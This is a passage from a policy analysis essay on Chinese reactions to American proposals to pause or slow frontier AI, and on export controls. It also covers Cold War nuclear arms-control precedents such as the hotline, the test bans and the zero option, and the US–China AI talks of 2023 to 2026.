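- *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

The last two probably had more than a million Chinese readers, either each or combined. Of the 61 sources, 52 (about 85%) summarised the essays without taking a position. Only 43% mentioned US–China competition, although it is central to all four essays. The share was 60% among sources covering *AI 2027* and 18% among those covering Amodei's essay.

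Chinese editors often softened or removed passages that named China or the Communist Party as an adversary. The financial outlet Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the party as a threat. The fellow thinks that editors mostly made these cuts without instructions from the state, and that their readers may also care more about technology than geopolitics.

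So the sensitive subjects were rivalry and the party, while the warnings about losing control of AI were taken seriously. But none of the four essays proposes a treaty to halt AI, and a neutral summary doesn't show that its readers trust the author. Many readers also saw a version that left out the passages most likely to offend. State-affiliated outlets and institutions paid little attention to any of the essays.

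AI Frontiers cites another example of Chinese coverage it considers sympathetic, this time of a proposal closer to a maximal demand. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the danger of extinction from AI with the Chinese academics Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. A prominent Chinese commentary, which several websites carried, emphasized Sanders's proposals for a treaty like the nuclear agreements of the Cold War.

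### Who sees a trap

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese officials naturally view any American diplomatic initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap".

Sullivan dealt with Beijing at the highest level, but he was giving his impression of what other people think. He was also talking about US government initiatives, not a petition from a non-profit. The article's example is the dispute over export controls in Geneva in 2024, when nobody had proposed a treaty. Sullivan also thought Chinese officials found the most extreme dangers "a bit abstract", which could explain a cool response even if they weren't suspicious. The two governments still agreed on the nuclear-AI statement six months after the Geneva meeting.

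In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, provided that leading laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions and could verify that the others had stopped. Five researchers at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai responded in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), mainly with suspicion of Anthropic's commercial motives. The company had filed to list its shares three days before the proposal, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and it released two new models five days after it.

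The Fudan researchers also doubt that a pause could work. They argue that laboratories can hide training runs more easily than countries can hide missile silos, that several generations of models would come out while diplomats negotiated, and that no agreement could cover thousands of start-ups and open-source developers.

The researchers give less space to rivalry between states. They warn that pauses led by companies could become "instruments of geopolitical competition" and point to Anthropic's work for American intelligence agencies. They also report the suspicion that Anthropic wants to freeze the competition, but this comes from American critics, who were mostly thinking of Anthropic's business rivals.

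People's Daily (2026) comes closer to an official voice. Its 25 June commentary on the "China AI threat" narrative objects to an American lobby group's social media campaign, accusations that Chinese companies took Anthropic's data, and a bill in Congress to restrict research cooperation. The commentary is not about a pause, but in it Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, argues that some Americans stretch the idea of national security to justify containment. The experts it quotes want the two countries to cooperate more on governing AI.

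### The reaction to Amodei's slowdown

Chinese state media did attack an essay that Amodei published on 12 September 2026. In it he asked the industry to slow the pace of frontier AI and wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei did not demand a binding halt, but his proposal was far more prominent than any of the treaties campaigners have drafted.

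Amodei's slowdown plan also came with demands aimed at China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

Global Times replied the next day with an editorial accusing Amodei of using safety as cover for a technological blockade. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the editorial as saying his essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes the editorial's claim that he wanted to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

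According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026), Global Times objected to choking off China's development first, to widen the gap, and only then negotiating a slowdown with Beijing. It listed three measures, but not the slowdown itself, as the hidden agenda: the ban on chip sales, action against distillation (training a model on a rival model's answers), and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work).

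A China Daily editorial on 14 September came closer to attacking the slowdown itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the newspaper accused the three American executives of trying to hold back China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic.

The Foreign Ministry's response was milder. Asked about the essay, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. He didn't call slowing down a form of containment.

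Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, came nearer to that claim when he told Global Times that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian he thinks Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to entrench the American lead (reported in Enikos.gr, *Κίνα*).

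Some Chinese commentators connect a slowdown with a frozen American lead, but they also see containment in the opposite policy. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported on 16 September that several experts thought both the executives who wanted to slow down and the officials who refused were trying to hold China back. One of them was the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he says of AI companies in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). If calling for a slowdown and refusing one both count as containment, dropping the call would not remove these commentators' suspicion.

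All of this was a response to the head of a leading American AI company. Chinese officials appear not to have commented publicly on the treaties that PauseAI and MIRI propose.

### The halt or the export controls?

Export controls could explain most of this suspicion, even if no one were campaigning for a treaty. One way to check is to compare Chinese reactions to proposals with and without limits aimed at China. The American order of June 2026 is a useful case because it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models without requiring anyone to stop developing AI. A China Daily opinion piece, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), compared the order to Cold War tactics.

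| Case in 2026 | Halt or slowdown? | New limits on Chinese access? | Chinese reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's panel, April | Treaty proposed | None reported | Sympathetic commentary; two Chinese academics took part |
| Anthropic's report, June | Conditional pause on equal terms | None in the proposal | Fudan researchers mainly suspect commercial motives |
| US order on Anthropic's models, June | No | Yes, along with all other foreigners | Opinion piece compares it to Cold War tactics |
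| Amodei's essay, September | Industry slowdown | Yes | State newspapers allege containment |

Talk of containment and the Cold War was strongest in response to proposals that would limit Chinese access, whether or not they also called for a slowdown. But these are only four cases, and they differ in other ways. State newspapers had more reason to answer Amodei's essay, which appeared less than two weeks before a summit and had the support of two famous rivals, than to answer Sanders, a senator with little influence over Trump's policy.

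Timing also favours the export control explanation, because the controls began before the open letter of March 2023 made a pause a prominent idea. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, traces the restrictions through three US administrations in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). The first Trump administration restricted individual companies such as Huawei. In 2022 the Biden administration limited China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and in 2024 it added memory chips and software tools. It called this policy a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but Cai says the range of restricted technologies kept growing. Officials who have watched that expansion have reason to doubt that any new American limit will stay narrow.

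Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in comments to WYSO: if Washington wants Beijing's help with frontier AI safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Export controls can't explain every objection to a slowdown. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported on a December 2026 forum in Hong Kong where senior Chinese AI figures discussed the subject. Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said, "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Both could hold these views even without export controls.

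Chinese diplomats may sincerely resent the controls and also find the complaint useful in bargaining. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts China's claims that it isn't interested in the most advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times reports his doubts alongside a pattern in earlier negotiations, in which Beijing stressed that it was behind and won concessions.

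### Why a freeze looks worse from behind

The same rule can affect two countries differently. Suppose American AI systems score 100 on a capability scale and gain 10 points a year, while Chinese systems score 90 and gain 15. China would catch up in two years, when both reach 120. If both countries stop today, the 10-point gap lasts as long as the halt. If both halve their pace, China needs four years to catch up. Both countries lose progress in either case, but the follower also has to wait longer to catch up.

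A halt could also lock in an American lead if export controls came first. If controls cut China's gain to 5 points a year for two years before the halt, American systems would be at 120 and Chinese systems at 100, and the halt would freeze that 20-point gap. Without the controls, there would be no gap. Global Times accused Amodei of wanting this sequence.

On some measures, the gap between American and Chinese models is small. Global Times, in the article that Sputnik carried, cited a Stanford report that puts the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. But a halt on training would not necessarily stop either country from buying chips. If the American stock of chips kept growing while export controls held back China's, the United States would have a larger advantage when training resumed.

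A treaty that offered parity might reduce these objections. In the example, with a shared ceiling of 130 points, Chinese systems would reach it in two years and eight months and American ones in three years. Plan A's common ceiling is similar. But if export controls kept China's gain at 5 points a year, China would need eight years to reach the ceiling, and the promised parity would mean little. So the deal would also have to ease the controls, or China would need enough chips of its own.

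According to Chen, Amodei wanted democracies to slow AI development only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. This condition makes a slowdown easier for American politicians to accept, but it also gives Chinese critics their best evidence that the purpose is containment.

Reciprocity might be easier for Washington to grant. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the conditions for cooperation that Cai set out in May 2026. She wanted the two sides to share safety information with each other, and said China would not accept "being folded passively into" assessment systems that the United States had designed alone. She also wanted cooperation to stay within a few high-risk subjects and to include developing countries. MIRI's draft would partly meet the demand for reciprocity by giving China a veto from the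 start, but its council would initially have only two members.

A proposal for a halt that was written jointly, with equal inspections and a route to parity, would be much harder to describe as a plan to keep China behind. These terms might therefore change how Chinese officials see the proposal, though little public evidence suggests that any of them would persuade Beijing to accept it.

### Chinese support for limits on AI

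Chinese leaders have themselves warned about losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such statements from officials and scientists. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in 2025 against reckless competition between countries, and China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023 that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".

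MIRI wants a treaty, so it has an interest in finding a willing partner in Beijing, and it chose quotations that suggest one. The officials it quotes support international rules and human control, mostly through the United Nations, but none of them endorses a halt. An emergency stop button is also much less than a ban on training. Only one of the collection's 12 entries, on Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, records clear support for a pause. He signed both the March 2023 open letter and the later statement on extinction.

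Yi's signature shows that a Chinese scientist can support a pause without treating it as an American plot. He went on to help lead China's AI safety institute. But at the Hong Kong forum, his colleague Xue Lan, who joined him on the Sanders panel, didn't favour a slowdown, although he believes AI systems have already begun to help improve themselves, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

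Some of Amodei's concerns also appear in the government's technical documents. On the day China Daily attacked his motives, Chinese standards officials published a new safety framework in which they warned about AI's tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia, a consultancy in Beijing, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people might assume.

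### Has the distrust spread to smaller measures?

Distrust of a pause could damage the hotline only by making Chinese officials or advisers less willing to support it. The best public evidence on this comes from people and newspapers that rejected a slowdown and also commented on modest measures.

Gong Ke objected to a slowdown, but at the same forum he said the two governments should put their new incident mechanism into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. The China Daily editorial that called the slowdown a "coordinated play" also welcomed the planned official talks on AI safety, saying they offered "opportunities for practical engagement".

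Cai's proposals also changed little after Anthropic called for a conditional pause. In May she listed incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning among the areas for cooperation. In August, two months after Anthropic's call and after her centre had criticised it, she again proposed incident notification and emergency channels, along with common ways to test models. She thought cooperation suited problems that cross borders and can be addressed without either country revealing its most sensitive technology. A hotline meets those conditions much more easily than a treaty with inspections.

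The Chinese government's behaviour suggests the same. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. Ambassador Xie Feng had talked in May about checking the brakes before setting off. After the summit he again said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). A Chinese diplomat could still use this language after the row over the essay.

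This evidence is limited because the governments had planned their talks before the essay appeared and might have agreed on more without it. Officials could also support a hotline in public but send junior staff, share little information or delay the details. In December, The Free Press Journal said the channel's status was unclear and that the two senior officials responsible did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. It did not connect this with calls for a slowdown.

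Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University blames talk of an "AI race" for the lack of trust and sees distrust spreading to practical cooperation. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also mentions export controls and investment restrictions, but not demands for a pause.

On the public record, there is suspicion of American limits, and some Chinese commentators extend it to a slowdown. Nobody has shown that suspicion of a slowdown leads to suspicion of modest measures, and several of the strongest critics of a slowdown support such measures. This could change if the US government itself proposed a halt, because Sullivan's warning about a trap would then apply directly.

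## What happened to small measures in nuclear arms control

During the Cold War, the US and Soviet governments themselves made sweeping demands. They asked each other to hand atomic energy to an international authority, abolish their armies, stop all nuclear tests and scrap whole classes of missile. They also agreed on some modest measures, including the first hotline. Four episodes show how the large demands affected the small measures, although historians disagree about why each agreement came when it did.

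| Large demand | Who made it | Response | Smaller measure that followed | Time from demand to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International authority over atomic energy, 1946 | United States | Moscow wanted a ban on the bomb first, and kept its veto | Hotline, 1963 | 17 years |
| General and complete disarmament, 1959 | Soviet Union, then both sides with rival plans | No agreed plan | Hotline, 1963 | Almost 4 years |
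| Ban on all nuclear tests, 1955 | Soviet Union, later also the United States and Britain | Deadlock over inspections | Ban on all but underground tests, 1963 | 8 years |
| No medium-range missiles in Europe, 1981 | United States | Moscow refused, then largely accepted | Hotline upgrade, 1984; risk reduction centres, 1987 | Under 3 years; almost 6 years |

### The Baruch Plan

The first talks on international control of atomic energy began with a small success. In December 1945, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets surprised the American secretary of state by agreeing to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. They insisted only that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters, because they had a veto there.

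American advisers then designed a much larger plan, under which an international authority would own the facilities and materials needed for atomic weapons worldwide. They left out any mention of punishment so as not to suggest that they mistrusted Moscow. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added that violators must face "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises his plan and six other proposals from 1944 to 1946.

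Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. He later rejected Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", so the two sides could not salvage any part of the plan. Ten members of the UN commission voted for it that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from taking effect. The first Cold War agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear dangers was the 1963 hotline (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*).

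The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly called the Baruch Plan a device for keeping the American atomic monopoly, much as Chinese critics now say that a slowdown would freeze an American lead. But the Soviet documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggest that a gentler proposal would have fared no better, so the plan's failure may not be a warning against starting big. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said some 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

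The same documents show that the American and Soviet governments still reached some agreement while they were fighting over Baruch's plan. When the Americans complained that Soviet proposals did not provide for control, Molotov suggested adding international inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. On 14 December a committee of the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on arms reductions, based on an American draft with most of Molotov's changes. The measure was modest, and both governments went on building bombs.

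### General disarmament and the hotline

In September 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed to the United Nations that countries abolish nearly all their armed forces, a plan known as general and complete disarmament. President Kennedy presented an American version in September 1961. The following year, the two sides submitted rival draft treaties to an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva.

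The hotline was a minor clause in the American and Soviet disarmament drafts of 1962. According to the State Department's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the American draft of April proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government, and the Soviet Union added improved communications to its own draft in July. Both governments now supported the idea in writing, but the Soviet Union would not agree to it separately from the rest of its disarmament programme.

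The Cuban missile crisis followed in October. On 12 December the United States submitted a paper listing several ways to reduce the risk of war, which it said governments could adopt together or one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the hotline on 5 April 1963. The two sides signed the agreement on 20 June, 190 days after the American paper, and the line opened on 30 August.

People who favour bold proposals can say that the disarmament drafts got officials to write a hotline into national policy before they urgently needed one. Critics can reply that Moscow's draft would have delayed the hotline until armies were abolished. The dates are consistent with both claims. But the drafts deserve only part of the credit for the hotline. Miller notes that people had raised the idea without success as early as 1958, before Khrushchev's proposal.

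The agreement was also simple. It specified two teletype terminals, a cable route, a backup radio circuit and who would pay for what. The American paper had advised against trying to list every situation in which leaders might use the line. The two governments did not specify any until 1971, when a separate agreement on accidents listed some, such as missile launches that the other side might misunderstand. The hotline was able to start work without agreed triggers, and the governments gained eight years of experience with it in the meantime.

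Having a hotline does not guarantee that governments will use it to calm a crisis. The State Department says Washington used its hotline to Moscow during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to prevent misunderstanding of American fleet movements. In Miller's account, the 20 messages sent during that war included a Soviet threat of military action, and President Johnson responded by moving the fleet closer to Syria. Neither side had used the line in the tense weeks before the fighting.

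Kennedy (1963) called the US–Soviet hotline "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament" and hoped for wider measures. The next measure, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, came within seven weeks, but governments had already been arguing over a test ban for eight years.

### A full test ban and a partial one

The nuclear testing talks are the best evidence on crowding out, because the two sides had both a large and a small measure under discussion for four years.

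Public alarm had started the push for a test ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with almost twice the expected force, and radioactive fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in May 1955, in a plan that also called for closing all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, regard the proposals of those years mainly as propaganda. Until January 1959, the Western powers made a ban conditional on other arms control, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*.

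Formal talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and the three nuclear powers of the time stopped testing for almost three years. The difficulty was underground tests, because instruments could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Washington therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but Khrushchev thought they would be spies. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "we were in a relatively weak position" (quoted in Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

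The argument narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. In the early 1960s the Americans usually proposed 20, based on sampling a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. By 1963 Kennedy would accept seven inspections, while Khrushchev offered two or three. If inspectors chose tremors at random, they would have had a 7% chance of visiting the site of a single secret test under the American offer and at most a 3% chance under the Soviet one. Intelligence about where to look would have raised both chances.

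According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, some participants saw five inspections as the obvious compromise. But neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress, and Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his influence with his colleagues to offer three. The two sides' numbers differed partly because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had, an error that secrecy hid for years. Even if they had agreed on a number, the two sides would still have had to settle who the inspectors would be, how large an area they could search and how many automatic detectors each country would host.

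A partial ban didn't require inspections on the other side's territory, because each side could detect tests in the air, under water and in space from outside it. The United States and Britain offered some form of partial ban in April 1959, September 1961 and August 1962. The Soviet Union turned down each offer, saying it wanted a complete ban. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev changed his mind. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text in ten days, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

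Because Moscow held out for the large measure, the small one was not agreed until more than four years after it was first offered. In 1961 and 1962 alone, the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons, many of them in the atmosphere.

American officials also let the pursuit of a full ban delay an offer of a partial one. In January 1959 John McCone, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, suggested offering a ban on atmospheric tests only. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called this politically impossible. He argued that even if there was only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept a full ban on American terms, the United States had to keep asking for it or take the blame if the talks failed. President Eisenhower offered a partial ban anyway about ten weeks later.

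Western governments also feared that a loosely verified agreement would set a precedent that weakened their bargaining position in later talks, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), from an oral history archive of American diplomats.

Yet Moscow may have wanted a respectable excuse to keep testing. It rejected the September 1961 offer in the same month that it resumed atmospheric tests, under pressure from its own military. If so, it might have found another excuse even if it had never asked for a full ban. The four-year delay shows that a large demand can be used to block a small measure, but not that the demand caused the delay.

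The partial ban can also be read as a fallback that the demand for a complete ban made possible. Kennedy told his envoy to seek a complete ban and settle for a limited one if necessary, and the State Department credits the "long years of discussion" with reducing the areas of disagreement. But the longest arguments had been about inspections, which the final treaty didn't need. The partial ban had also been available since 1959, so it wasn't the kind of new concession that makes asking for more and then retreating effective.

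Historians give different reasons for Khrushchev's change of mind. Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, call the treaty a direct response to public and scientific concern about the environmental damage from testing. On their reading, the campaign against testing deserves much of the credit, though many campaigners had wanted a complete ban. Burr and Montford put more weight on diplomacy, citing private messages between the leaders, Kennedy's conciliatory speech of June 1963, Soviet fears of a West German bomb and Khrushchev's wish to isolate China.

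### Relief from fallout, and more tests underground

The treaty removed the danger that people noticed most. Kimball and Boese argue that this also weakened public pressure for a complete ban. The military in Washington supported the treaty in return for a promise of aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford go further, saying it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The drop in public pressure that Kimball and Boese describe resembles the result of the experiments in which offering a green nudge reduced support for a carbon tax.

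The negotiators had tried to preserve the larger goals. In the preamble, the three governments named general and complete disarmament as their "principal aim" and said they sought to end all test explosions "for all time". In the first article, they added that the partial ban should not hinder a complete one.

The 1963 treaty kept the three signatories from going back to open-air tests, but further progress was slow. A 1974 agreement limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Six countries tried to use the 1963 treaty's amendment clause to turn it into a full ban, but at a 1991 conference the United States made clear that it would block them. Governments did not finish the text of a comprehensive treaty until 1996, 33 years after the first treaty, and it has never entered into force.

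Defenders of the partial test ban see more value in it. The State Department, in a passage the Nuclear Museum quotes, concedes that it had little practical effect on weapons development but says it set an important precedent. The historian Richard Rhodes ranks it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as one of the most effective barriers to the spread of nuclear weapons. A full ban was out of reach in July 1963 because Khrushchev refused to allow even a single inspection. At most, the partial ban prevented a complete ban some years later, and nobody can say whether the two governments would have agreed to one.

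### The zero option and the freeze

In December 1979 NATO decided to place new American medium-range missiles in Western Europe to match the Soviet SS-20, while trying to negotiate limits on both. On 18 November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20 and its older equivalents.

This "zero option" asked the Soviet Union to destroy existing missiles in return for the United States not deploying its planned ones. In ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), a diplomat remembers the exchange as zero for perhaps 1,200 or 1,400. He recalls that people saw the proposal as "impossible and ridiculous" and as an attempt to sabotage the talks. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev made a counterproposal within a week. When the American missiles arrived in late 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out.

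Compromises failed in these years. According to a State Department history, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), 1987*, some of Reagan's officials considered proposing partial reductions, but he preferred either a meaningful cut or no agreement. In 1982 the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart worked out a deal during a walk in the woods, but their governments rejected it. In 1985 the two sides discussed an interim agreement that would let each keep a token number of missiles, but they did not reach one. Up to this point, it was reasonable to conclude that the zero option had crowded out every realistic alternative.

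The zero option, which experts had dismissed, became the basis of the INF Treaty, while compromises considered more practical failed. Mikhail Gorbachev revived the idea at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 and suggested including shorter-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It required on-site inspections, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, according to Brookings (2016).

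Smaller measures advanced separately from the missile talks. On 17 July 1984, while those talks were still suspended, the two governments agreed to add fax machines to the hotline (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement … To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link*). In September 1987, three months before the missile treaty, they agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, linked offices for exchanging notices of events such as missile launches. The fax agreement is good evidence that a deadlock over a large demand need not prevent agreement on a hotline. However, it upgraded a line that had existed for 21 years, and creating a new one may be harder.

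Accounts still disagree about why Moscow changed its answer. The magazine introduction to Reagan's *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons* (1981) says the critics who called his offer unrealistic were wrong, and stresses that the United States went ahead with its missiles. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) credits Gorbachev with restarting the negotiations. The zero option alone can't explain the change, because Moscow rejected much the same American demand in 1983 that it accepted in 1987. The missiles and Gorbachev both arrived between those dates, so the timing can't separate those two explanations.

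Gorbachev's own sweeping demands also caused delay. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The United States dismissed the proposal but offered to phase out the medium-range missiles by 1989, according to *1987 Nuclear Disarmament*. The State Department history attributes the 1986 deadlock to a different demand, that Reagan give up his missile defence research. Talks on the missiles progressed again once Gorbachev was willing to negotiate them separately from missile defence, stalled when he restored the condition, and succeeded after he dropped it.

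The American freeze movement is the closest of these cases to today's pause campaigns. It wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands of people rallied for a freeze in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution supporting one the next year. Reagan opposed a freeze because he thought it would lock in a Soviet advantage, and neither government adopted one.

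European protesters may have had more influence. Some NATO governments worried that giving up the missiles would leave them exposed to larger Soviet armies, and the State Department history calls public support for the zero option "decisive" in getting them to agree. Public support helped this large measure but had no clear effect on the hotline upgrade or the risk reduction centres.

### What crises did

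The Cuban missile crisis best explains the timing of the hotline. During the crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive, and the Americans had to guess what Khrushchev meant when he sent two contradictory letters. A direct line could fix this communication problem, and both governments could act quickly because they had already written such a line into their drafts.

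The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a weaker effect on the test ban. It made both leaders keener to agree on something, but they spent the next six months failing to agree on a full ban, and Khrushchev kept refusing a partial one until the late spring of 1963. The crisis did not resolve the dispute over inspections, and the negotiators reached a treaty only by leaving out underground tests.

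Other crises stopped small measures that were nearly ready. In the spring of 1960, negotiators had agreed on the outline of a ban on all nuclear tests except small underground ones, which would be halted temporarily. A summit in Paris still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the halt. Then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 stopped the missile talks for almost two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nitze on INF Terminology*. The spy plane and the invasion each gave one side a grievance against the other, whereas the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments about the same danger.

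The hotline would probably have been set up without the demand for general disarmament, since the idea was older and the Cuban missile crisis gave both governments a reason to adopt it. The zero option played no obvious part in the 1984 hotline upgrade. The partial test ban is harder to judge. Without pressure for a complete ban, the governments might have accepted a partial one in 1959, or they might never have opened talks. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, describes the Western offer of that year as a first step towards a comprehensive treaty, so even the partial proposal came out of the effort to ban all tests.

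In all three successful episodes, how governments handled their large demands mattered more than whether they had them. The hotline talks made progress when Washington offered the hotline separately from disarmament, and the missile treaty talks did so when Gorbachev stopped tying the treaty to missile defence. The partial test ban includes the larger aims in its preamble, where they are not binding.

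### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Four episodes are a small sample, and they are famous because they ended in a treaty or a memorable failure. Small proposals that failed with little notice are easy to miss. For example, a 1958 conference in Geneva on preventing surprise attacks ended without a result, and few people now draw lessons from it. If large demands killed many such proposals, a list of well-known agreements would not show it. The list could also omit cases where a bold demand helped an obscure proposal.

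Governments made most of the large demands in nuclear arms control, and they could refuse to set up a hotline until disarmament was agreed. PauseAI and MIRI can't block a smaller agreement in this way. Campaigners' drafts also can't give a small measure the official standing that the hotline got from the American and Soviet drafts in 1962. The campaigns against nuclear fallout and for a nuclear freeze are better comparisons for AI campaigns, but they worked mainly by influencing public opinion in democracies, and historians can't easily separate their effect on the Soviet government from other causes.

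Weapons are also easier to count than AI capability. Inspectors can watch a missile being destroyed, and an explosion in the atmosphere leaves traces that other countries can detect. Two models of the same size can have very different abilities, and an improved algorithm leaves no comparable physical trace. The partial test ban covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other country, and an AI agreement limited in the same way might cover very little. The success of the zero option is therefore a poor guide to the chances of an AI treaty. The difficulty of verification matters less for a hotline or a joint statement.

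Even a hotline is harder to arrange for AI in one respect. In 1963 the American and Soviet governments controlled the weapons they needed to talk about, so each leader could get the facts from his own military. With AI, a company will often be the first to learn of an accident, and it may not report it.

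## What happened to the small US–China measures, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments took almost three years to go from their first high-level talk about the dangers of AI to an agreement on an incident channel. In that time they also agreed on the nuclear-AI statement, but they still have no shared definitions. If demands for a treaty slowed or helped these measures, there should be some sign of it in what the people involved said and did.

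### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, and the two sides authorised talks for the following year. The first open letter calling for a pause had come out almost eight months earlier, and it evidently hadn't turned Chinese leaders against a hotline.

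The talks opened in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, which faded once the Chinese delegates turned to export controls. Beijing may also have preferred to wait for the result of the US presidential election, which was months away, although nobody in the article gives this as a cause.

### A statement in Lima, then a long gap

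In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima and agreed on the nuclear-AI statement. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, later called it "a breaking of the seal", because it showed the two governments could agree on something about AI. Negotiators had chosen a much narrower subject than in Geneva, and the statement needed no office, staff or equipment.

Sullivan says he advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested". In early September 2026, Xiao found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official conversation about AI.

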